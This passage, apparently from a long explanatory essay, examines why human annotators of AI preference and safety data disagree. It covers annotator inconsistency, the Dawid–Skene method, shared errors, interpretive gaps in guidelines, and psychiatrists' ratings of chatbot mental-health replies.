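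The reactor prompts ask for much the same thing, but one asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdowns. The first sounds like sabotage and the second a little like bad engineering, so an annotator could hold a firm view about sabotage and still rate them differently. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. That researcher also predicted which prompt would get the higher rating in four other pairs, and in 7.9% of cases the ratings went the other way by more than 15 points. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a consistent view that would produce both ratings, though misreading the scale could.

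#### The harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators from the whole group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how they calculated the percentage. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts differed from the whole group's when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. The published figure may be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.67%. In that case, leaving out the less consistent half would flip only 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%. Dropping a random half of the annotators would probably flip some close verdicts too, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

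A bigger problem is that the inconsistency score can penalize annotators for distinguishing between prompts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues estimated inconsistency by dividing the variance of each annotator's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 90 therefore appears perfectly consistent. Another annotator might give a 20 when someone asks about self-injury in order to avoid the risks, and an 80 when someone asks the same without giving a reason. The wording test treats a difference in that direction as correct, but it raises the annotator's inconsistency score.

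This affects how to interpret the other main result, that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive. But it is at least as likely that people who judge each prompt on its own, rather than by its topic, find more prompts harmless. Removing those people would then make the labels stricter without making them more valid.

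#### Replies to the argument

Inattention, rather than a lack of opinions, could explain many of the swings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with content and wording, which makes it unlikely that a few people clicking at random produced all of it. But someone can pass an attention check and still score a greeting without thinking, so inattention remains a good explanation for the swings on generic content. Slower work and better pay might fix inattention, while annotators who have no opinion need a "no preference" option.

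Another reply is that a better statistical model could account for the inconsistency. If an annotator prefers response A to response B in 75% of contexts, a model can treat this as a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to handle constructed preferences. They object to handling non-attitudes the same way, since there is no preference to estimate. If people without an opinion answer at random, however, their votes split about evenly and the model correctly finds no preference. But if something irrelevant, such as length or position, pushes their answers in one direction, a non-attitude looks like a preference, and collecting more votes makes that preference look more certain.

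Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that showing annotators 5% of the items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This seems cheap for a direct measurement of consistency, which most preference datasets lack. They concede that nobody yet knows how widespread the problem is, or whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models. They also note that repeated items would not expose an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that person would be consistent.

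### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Majority voting counts every annotator equally. An evaluator would want to give more weight to labels from more accurate annotators, but without an answer key it isn't obvious who they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a version of this problem for medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true answers.

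Their method estimates the labels and the annotators' error rates together. It can start with the majority vote as provisional labels. It compares each annotator's answers with those labels to estimate how often that person answers "safe" for safe replies and how often for unsafe ones. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label, re-estimates the rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

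Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of the recalculation, here with "unsafe" and "safe" in place of their numbered categories. Suppose that 20% of replies are unsafe and that three annotators have these rates:

| Annotator | Marks an unsafe reply "unsafe" | Marks a safe reply "unsafe" | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Safe |

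If the reply is unsafe, annotator 3 must have made a mistake that happens 10% of the time. To compare the two possibilities, multiply how common each kind of reply is by the probability of the three labels:

unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The first number is 11% of the total, so the reply is probably safe, even though two of the three annotators marked it unsafe. This is partly because most replies are safe. But even if safe and unsafe replies were equally common, the probability that this one is unsafe would be only 34%, because annotators 1 and 2 so often mark safe replies as unsafe.

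It may seem impossible to learn these rates without knowing any true labels, but the pattern of agreement contains enough information. Take a simple case with two equally common labels, independent errors, and annotators who are equally accurate on both labels. Two annotators with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *A* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to:

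2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The left side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for these three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the third gives (2*p* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2*p* − 1 is 0.8 and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for annotator 2 and 70% for annotator 3.

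However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. If the three annotators were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree with each other exactly as often. The evaluator can't rule this out from the labels, and so has to assume that annotators are mostly right. The derivation also assumes that annotators' errors are independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer carries no further information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, describes this as the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model.

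The model works well when these assumptions are reasonable. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to infer which meaning a word had in each sentence from the labels of up to 25 crowdworkers. For most sentences it assigned one meaning a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdworkers' labels also cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels. But the model calculates these probabilities by taking its assumptions as true, so a high probability isn't evidence that the assumptions hold.

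Assuming that each item has one true label causes problems when people disagree for good reasons. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the model to DICES, a collection of safety ratings with many raters per item. In the version with more than 100 raters per item, the model gave its chosen label a probability above 99% for 98% of the items. This happens because the model treats each vote as separate evidence. If 20 annotators who are each right 70% of the time split 13 to 7, the six extra votes multiply the odds that the majority is right by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161. If the two labels are equally common, the majority's label then has a probability above 99%, even though seven of the 20 annotators rejected it.

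On DICES, the model estimated that annotators recognized unsafe items about 80% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance. The model can represent disagreement only as incompetence, so it treated disagreement about what is safe that way. Kohli shows that the model's labels are much further from the full range of opinion than simple vote counts are, which matters to anyone who wants to know how divided people are. Kohli acknowledges that this doesn't show the vote counts are closer to the truth, if there is one.

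Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference labels. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie, but say it need not be an objectively correct answer. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the method labelled 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple vote combination. On a second dataset, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Many comparisons that usually enter the training data with a winner may therefore not have a clear one.

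Huang and colleagues removed the ties, gave more weight to comparisons on which accurate annotators agreed, and trained models on the result. One version of Llama 3 improved from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a model judge, and most other scores also rose. This is decent evidence that the method selects useful training data, but it doesn't show that the inferred preferences are the true ones. The HelpSteer2 result is also hard to interpret as a measure of people's accuracy, because the dataset doesn't identify annotators. Huang and colleagues treated the first label in every record as coming from one annotator, the second as coming from another, and so on.

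### High agreement with a shared error

None of these methods can detect an error that most annotators share. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two labels. If both labels occur, their kappa is a perfect 1. They also describe a milder case, in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed more often than their accuracy justified.

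Shared errors can even raise agreement while they lower accuracy. Suppose again that each annotator is right 70% of the time, but that there are now two kinds of item. On ordinary items, which make up 80% of the total, each annotator is right 85% of the time. The rest are misleading, perhaps because the worse reply cites an official-looking source that doesn't exist, and each annotator is right only 10% of the time. The average is still 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 10% = 70%. Within each kind, errors are independent. This is how the figures compare with those for annotators who are right 70% of the time on every item:

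| | Errors fully independent | Some items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 58% | 76% |
| Kappa, if both labels are equally common | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 78% |

An evaluator who saw only the agreement figures would choose the second set of labels, which is worse. Adding annotators hardly helps, because the majority's accuracy can't rise above 80%, the share of items that aren't misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem with the same result, in which even a very large group is only as accurate as its shared evidence allows. The Dawid–Skene calculation also overestimates accuracy here. If three annotators agree with each other 76% of the time, (2*p* − 1)² is 0.52, which gives an estimated accuracy of 86%, although each annotator is right only 70% of the time.

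In this example, keeping only the items on which all five annotators agree makes the labels less accurate. The annotators are unanimous on 44% of the ordinary items and 59% of the misleading ones, so the filter raises the share of misleading items from 20% to 25%. The unanimous labels are right 75% of the time, compared with 78% for majority labels on the full set. If errors were fully independent, unanimous labels would be right almost 99% of the time.

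In real projects, evaluators rarely know which column of the table applies, and they can't tell from an agreement figure such as the 73% for InstructGPT's contractors. To find out whether annotators noticed the more helpful reply or just favored the longer one, evaluators need evidence other than the annotators' votes, such as a doctor's check of the medical claims or a few test pairs in which the longer reply is known to be worse.

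## How annotators interpret the question

The argument for majority voting assumes that all annotators answer the same question. But two people can read the same prompt, replies and guidelines and still answer different questions, because each has to fill in whatever the guidelines leave open. An *interpretive assumption* is what an annotator takes the question, the criterion or the user's situation to be in such a case. Showing annotators the same item twice won't expose it if they make the same assumption both times. (Benchmark questions can have similar gaps, like the CritPt problem that doesn't specify which spin operators to use.)

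Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and wants to know why. The replies in their illustration are cartoonish, but more sensible ones would raise the same problem:

- Reply A lists common causes, such as poor sleep, iron deficiency, depression and diabetes, and explains how each could produce these symptoms.
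- Reply B explains that nobody can identify the cause without an examination and advises the user to see a doctor this week.
- Reply C explains that stress and lack of sleep are the usual causes, suggests two weeks of regular sleep, and recommends a doctor if that doesn't help.

One annotator reads the message as a request for information, because the user asked *why*, and picks A. Another imagines someone who is ill and might put off seeing a doctor, takes "helpful" to mean good for the user's health, and picks B. A third imagines a worried person who is probably fine, and picks C. All three readings are reasonable, and the annotators may agree on every medical fact.

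Suppose one annotator ranks three replies A, C, B, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. C then beats both A and B by two votes to one. The gold labels would make C the clear winner, although only one annotator thought it was the best reply. If the guidelines told annotators to prefer the reply that most directly answers the user's question, the same three people might all pick A.

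The guidelines in this example do not specify who the user is, what "helpful" covers, which principle takes priority when two conflict, or whether annotators should give their own view or apply a rule. Annotators may also make assumptions about what the AI system can do.

### Who the user is

The answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking. A reply about antioxidants and alertness suits many people but not someone with a health condition that coffee could make worse. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to evaluate models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of them (53%) as needing more context.

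For each of these queries, Malaviya and colleagues had models write follow-up questions with plausible answers, for instance that the user has high blood pressure. Three human evaluators compared each pair of replies without this context, and three others compared the same pair with it. Depending on which models had written the replies, 66% to 71% of judgements matched the majority choice without the context and 71% to 75% did with it. These increases were not statistically significant. The percentages also overstate agreement, because a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Three people choosing at random between the two replies would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could also declare ties, as these evaluators could. Agreement was therefore weak even when everyone had the same description of the user.

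Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can change which model wins. Among human evaluators, this happened only when the models had also received the context and written new replies. On unchanged replies, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without the context and by 51% to 41% with it. On the new replies, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, perhaps only because it made better use of the context. Context had a much larger effect on the verdicts of model judges, reversing the winner for all three pairs of models even when the replies were unchanged. The human evaluators judged only 100 examples per pair, so the study could have missed a moderate effect among them.

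Assumptions about the user probably matter more when the criterion is safety. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had people with professional experience in health care or finance invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several compounding problems, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated advice from three models on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client. The same advice scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, between 5 and 6 for clients with low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. The researchers also tried adding to the prompts the details that real users said they would disclose, but the models' new replies didn't close the gap.

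The size of this gap is uncertain, because a model gave all the ratings and nobody checked them against human ones. A judge that reads a long list of a client's problems might lower its score for that reason alone. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) also relies on a model judge, but it uses real conversations from four countries. It includes four conversations that fell from the top safety score to the bottom when the judge received the user's profile. Some of the replies gave standard advice that was medically unsuitable for that user. Others sounded supportive, but the user's profile recorded an acute mental-health problem. An annotator who sees only the conversation has to imagine the user, and will miss these risks if they imagine an average person.

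### What "helpful" and "harmful" cover

Annotators who imagine the same user can still disagree about what makes a reply better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined comparisons on which annotators had disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted them by likely cause. A comparison could have several causes:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
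|---|---|---|
| Length of the replies | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Expertise that the reply assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one comparison, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Either could be what the user wanted. In another comparison, the user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked for an explanation, and the two replies were written for readers with different amounts of physics knowledge.

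Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want, not from annotators' mistakes. The examples support this, but the percentages are rough. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators, and a difference in length doesn't prove that anyone cared about length. The researchers also had to interpret their own categories, and when three of them independently classified another 50 comparisons from each dataset, their kappa was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

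Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators can share values and still mean different things by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". They recommend replacing a broad term like "high quality" with narrower ones, such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written", and giving examples of each. They also recommend cognitive interviews, a survey research method in which people explain how they understood a question. These interviews could reveal assumptions that repeated items miss.

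Some developers deliberately leave the criteria unspecified. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that this is especially common when the annotators are experts. The people collecting the data often feel it isn't their place to tell experts what to look for, and they expect the reward model to learn the relevant factors from the experts' choices. But experts also take shortcuts, for instance when they judge the quality of citations. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to give high scores to replies that merely look well sourced.

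### A personal view or a common standard

An annotator who thinks a policy is too strict has to know whose opinion the developer wants. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Annotators report their own beliefs under *descriptive* guidelines and apply someone else's written standard under *prescriptive* ones, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher who wants to know how many people find a reply offensive needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Prescriptive guidelines can be very long; a set for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

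To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, with different instructions. The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators:

| Question | Further guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
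| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who were asked about "criteria" and given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinion, probably because they also fell back on their own views. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement. Because annotators were assigned to groups at random, this is good evidence that instructions can create agreement among people who would otherwise disagree, but it isn't evidence that the standard itself is good.

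Under prescriptive guidelines, a kappa of 0.20 is therefore a problem, because either some annotators have misapplied the standard or the guidelines have gaps. Under descriptive guidelines, it may reflect the range of opinion that the researcher wanted to measure, although carelessness could produce the same kappa. A majority vote makes little sense in the descriptive case, because it discards that range. Measuring the range for a whole population also takes dozens or hundreds of representative annotators per item, far more than the three to five who judged each pair for HelpSteer3-Preference.

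Some recent preference data is explicitly descriptive. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to choose according to their own opinion, not an external rubric. InstructGPT's guidelines were closer to prescriptive, with definitions and rules for trade-offs. HH-RLHF falls in between. Its crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but developers train models on the labels as if they expressed a single standard. Röttger and colleagues had warned that such a mixture neither records the diversity of beliefs nor encodes one belief consistently.

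### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A developer can ask annotators about a written rule in two ways. For example, a company that bans its chatbot from telling users they are fit to drive could show annotators the rule and ask whether a reply breaks it. Or it could ask whether the reply tells the user they are fit to drive, without mentioning any rule, and count every "yes" as a violation. Logically, both questions should produce the same results.

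Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as "high skin exposure" in clothing or "high sugar content" in meals. For each setting, the researchers had crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people per item saw a list of features but not the rule, and marked which features were present. If a person marked any of the three prohibited features, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another twenty people read the rule, decided whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their verdict.

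People who answered the factual questions found more violations in all four settings. The share of people finding a violation was higher by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The average gap per item, counting differences in both directions, was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% among meals on which people often disagreed.

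Knowing the rule also affected what people reported seeing. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people marked the feature as present when they were judging a violation. The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues gave a further group the factual questions along with the purpose of the judgement, such as deciding whether someone could wear the clothes in an office or school. This tested whether the gap arose because people judging violations knew more about the situation, since an outfit can seem more revealing in an office than at a party. Giving the verdict before or after assessing the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

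The most plausible reason is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a harmless mistake in a description, but in a verdict it could make the owner lose an apartment. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. They don't regard the more lenient verdicts as errors, because people may be doing a different task.

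Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's verdicts on whether the rules were broken. Training on the factual labels made the classifiers find too many violations and reduced their accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, training on verdicts instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

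In these accuracy figures, the correct answers are people's direct verdicts. That is reasonable if the purpose is to automate the decisions people would make, but someone who thinks people are too lenient could prefer the factual labels. The rules were fictional and simple, and all the participants came from one crowdwork platform, so the gap could be quite different for chatbot policies. Still, a developer who turns a safety policy into a checklist of features should expect stricter labels than annotators would give if they saw the policy itself.

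### Which principle wins

Most guidelines contain more than one principle, and for the tired user, the principles of explaining accurately and referring people to experts favor different replies. Buyl and colleagues sort such cases with three definitions. For each principle, they ask which of two replies follows it better, or whether neither does. Exactly one of the following is then true:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favors a reply, and no principle favors the other one.
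- *Conflict*: at least one principle favors each reply.
- *Indifference*: no principle favors either reply.

Buyl and colleagues give an example in which the principles all favor a reply that just gives the number 911 over "You should call the emergency telephone number". In a consensus case like this, they say, annotators have no legitimate choice to make. In another example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert, so the principles conflict and annotators have to decide which matters more. Under indifference, when the principles favor neither reply, annotators can choose for any reason.

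Buyl and colleagues applied these definitions to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, using a list of 21 principles. Between 15% and 20% of the comparisons were conflicts, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. When there was a consensus, annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this "arbitrariness".

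In the study by Buyl and colleagues, GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favored, so a "consensus" is only agreement among GPT-4o's 21 verdicts. They acknowledge that even a single principle like "reject cruelty" can require interpretation. Their results suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal. When GPT-4o compared the replies without the principles, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of HH-RLHF cases and 6.9% of PKU-SafeRLHF cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6% and 7.7%. Human annotators' disagreement with the consensus therefore probably reflects, in part, GPT-4o's particular reading of the principles. People would have to check a sample of its verdicts to find out how much.

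The principles are a bigger problem, because the annotators never received them. Buyl and colleagues took the list from *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier project that wrote principles for a chatbot with public input. The list says that the AI should be obedient to the user and should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. Anthropic's crowdworkers were looking for harm and had no reason to apply either principle. Under the definition, a single principle is enough for a consensus. If GPT-4o rated one reply more obedient and marked the other 20 principles irrelevant, an annotator who rejected that reply as more harmful would count as choosing arbitrarily. So would one who preferred the other reply because it was clearer, since clarity isn't on the list. The 28.9% is therefore the rate at which annotators' choices differed from GPT-4o's ratings on principles the annotators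 were never given. It may include many careless choices, but it doesn't distinguish them from reasonable ones.

The cases where principles conflict reveal more about how annotators used their freedom. For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the annotators' choice matched one and went against the other. They then scored each principle the way the Bradley–Terry formula scores replies. In HH-RLHF, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty scored highest, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech scored low. This fits the instructions to look for harm. No principle won every time, so the annotators weren't following a strict ranking.

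Reward models trained on HH-RLHF learned much of this ordering. One reversed the annotators' order for 14% of pairs of principles and another for 21%, where a random order would reverse 50%. Buyl and colleagues then used these reward models to train language models, which reversed 71% and 44% of pairs, about as many as before the training. All these rankings also depend on GPT-4o's verdicts, but the contrast suggests that a reward model can learn annotators' unwritten priorities even when the language model trained with it does not.

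### What the annotator thinks the system can do

Annotators who label preferences for robots and vehicles usually compare two short recordings of behavior. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The car arrives safely in both recordings. Two annotators with the same values can still choose differently, because one trusts the car and prefers the short road to save time, while the other expects the car to drift a little when it tries to repeat the route and so prefers the long road.

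Dandekar and colleagues express this with a version of the formula for reward models:

P(annotator prefers path 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*V*₁ − *V*₂)))

*V*₁ and *V*₂ measure how much better the actions on each path are than what the system would normally do, assuming the system later behaves as the annotator expects. The constant *k* determines how reliably the annotator picks the path with the higher value. An existing preference model has the same form, but in that model the annotator expects the system to behave perfectly.

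A small example shows how a wrong expectation leads to a bad label. Suppose that a safe action is worth 0, while a risky action takes the system to a point where it can gain 10 or lose 10. If it makes the wrong choice there with probability *q*, the risky action is worth:

10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q*

An annotator who expects the system to choose wrongly 10% of the time values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If the trained system actually chooses wrongly 70% of the time, the action is worth −4, and training on the label has taught the system to take a risk it can't handle. An annotator who expects too many wrong choices makes a capable system too cautious.

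Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with cliffs, where the system sometimes moved at random. They trained the system on labels from simulated annotators who assumed different amounts of randomness. For three of the four levels of actual randomness, the system did best with annotators who assumed the correct level. When it moved at random 10% of the time, it did best with annotators who assumed it never moved at random.

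They also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Each group had 46 people after exclusions for failed attention checks and other quality problems.

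People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Seeing a crash might also make people more careful about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Written comments confirmed that the crash video lowered people's opinion of the car's abilities, but they did not confirm that this opinion changed people's choices.

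Something similar could happen with text, although Dandekar and colleagues didn't test it. Suppose one reply correctly calculates a child's dose of medicine and another refers the parent to a pharmacist. An annotator who believes chatbots are bad at arithmetic may choose the referral, even after checking that the calculation is right, because the next calculation might be wrong. The guidelines could settle this by stating whether annotators should judge the reply alone or the habit it would reinforce.

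### Can guidelines apply themselves?

A developer might hope to close all these gaps by writing better guidelines. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this can't fully succeed. The argument draws on hermeneutics, the branch of philosophy concerned with interpretation, which began with the reading of religious and classical texts. It has four premises:

1. Developers state principles such as "avoid harm" in general terms, so that they cover cases nobody has foreseen.
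2. In a particular case, a general principle can leave open which facts matter, how broadly to read it, and how much weight it has against other principles.
3. An annotator must still choose a reply, so somebody has to settle what the principle leaves open.
4. Adding more principles doesn't remove the need for judgement, because somebody has to decide whether and how those apply too.

Some labels therefore depend on judgements that aren't in the principles. The annotator or the person who wrote a tie-breaking rule may have made these judgements, and nobody can recover them from the label alone. A developer could truthfully say that annotators followed a published list of principles, even though the list omits the decisions that determined many of the labels.

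The argument depends mostly on the premise about adding principles, and Buyl and colleagues give a practical reason to accept it. A longer list would produce fewer cases of indifference but probably more conflicts. A developer could make each principle more specific to avoid conflicts, but then more comparisons would fall outside all of them. The premise about what principles leave open is true of some rules and cases much more than others. It takes little judgement to apply "respond in all lowercase", or to see that a reply encouraging a heavy drinker to drink more does not avoid harm.

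The conclusion matters more if unclear cases are common. Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues as showing that a substantial portion of preference data involves conflict or indifference. But conflicts make up only 15% to 20% of their comparisons, and the amount of indifference depends on which principles are on the list. The argument shows that some labels require interpretation, but it cannot establish that most do.

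Fixed comparisons can also leave out the most important interpretation. A good doctor might respond to the tired user by asking how long the problem has lasted. If neither candidate reply asks a question, an annotator can't express a preference for asking one. Razeghi therefore recommends evaluating what models write themselves, as well as their judgments of stored replies, because a model's choice to answer, refuse or ask for clarification is a way of applying its principles.

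Courts have the same problem, yet they treat most similar cases alike. Legislators write general laws, judges decide the unclear cases and publish their reasons, and later judges follow those decisions. Developers can do much the same by adding worked examples to the guidelines, having a senior reviewer decide disputed items, and treating each decision as a precedent for later annotators. In the experiment with hateful posts, detailed guidelines alone raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

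Such a system works only if reviewers can see how annotators reached their decisions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, along with the label. If two people disagree about the tired user, a reviewer could then see, instead of guessing from the labels, that one applied a rule about answering the question and the other a rule about possible illness. The developer could decide which rule has priority and add the case to the guidelines.

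Razeghi accepts most of this reply, and asks for judgements that people can trace and criticize, not for an end to interpretation. Röttger and colleagues showed how well detailed guidelines can work, but they also expect gaps to remain. Even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for disagreement, and annotators' biases can persist under explicit instructions. Precedents have the same limits as rules. Suppose the developer decides that reply C, with its two weeks of regular sleep, is the right one for the tired user. If the next user reports the same symptoms but adds that she had a baby a month ago, an annotator has to decide whether this is a different case.

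## Disagreement among experts and the case for a single label

When annotators disagree about medical advice because some of them know little medicine, hiring doctors can reduce the disagreement. A doctor will notice a wrong dose that a crowdworker misses. But doctors also have to decide what a chatbot should do for a troubled person, and their training may not settle that. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists agree on such decisions.

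### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. In one, the user has been drinking more often, his hangovers are affecting his work, and his wife wants him to cut back. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to every message. Three psychiatrists with four to 13 years of clinical experience spent 90 minutes together discussing the guidelines and comparing practice ratings. Each then independently rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one.

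| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
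| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By a common convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, so agreement was poor on every factor. But this measure makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because most averages were near 4 and the replies differed little in quality. Ratings were on average about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 5, the average distance is 0.44.

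The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. The average distance was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category, but in their figures the average for replies about hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

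In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and mostly accepted replies that couldn't. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat and not seek help. C emphasized culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot knows almost nothing about who is reading, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

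That last demand explains the lowest figure in the table. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

### Could better measurement resolve it?

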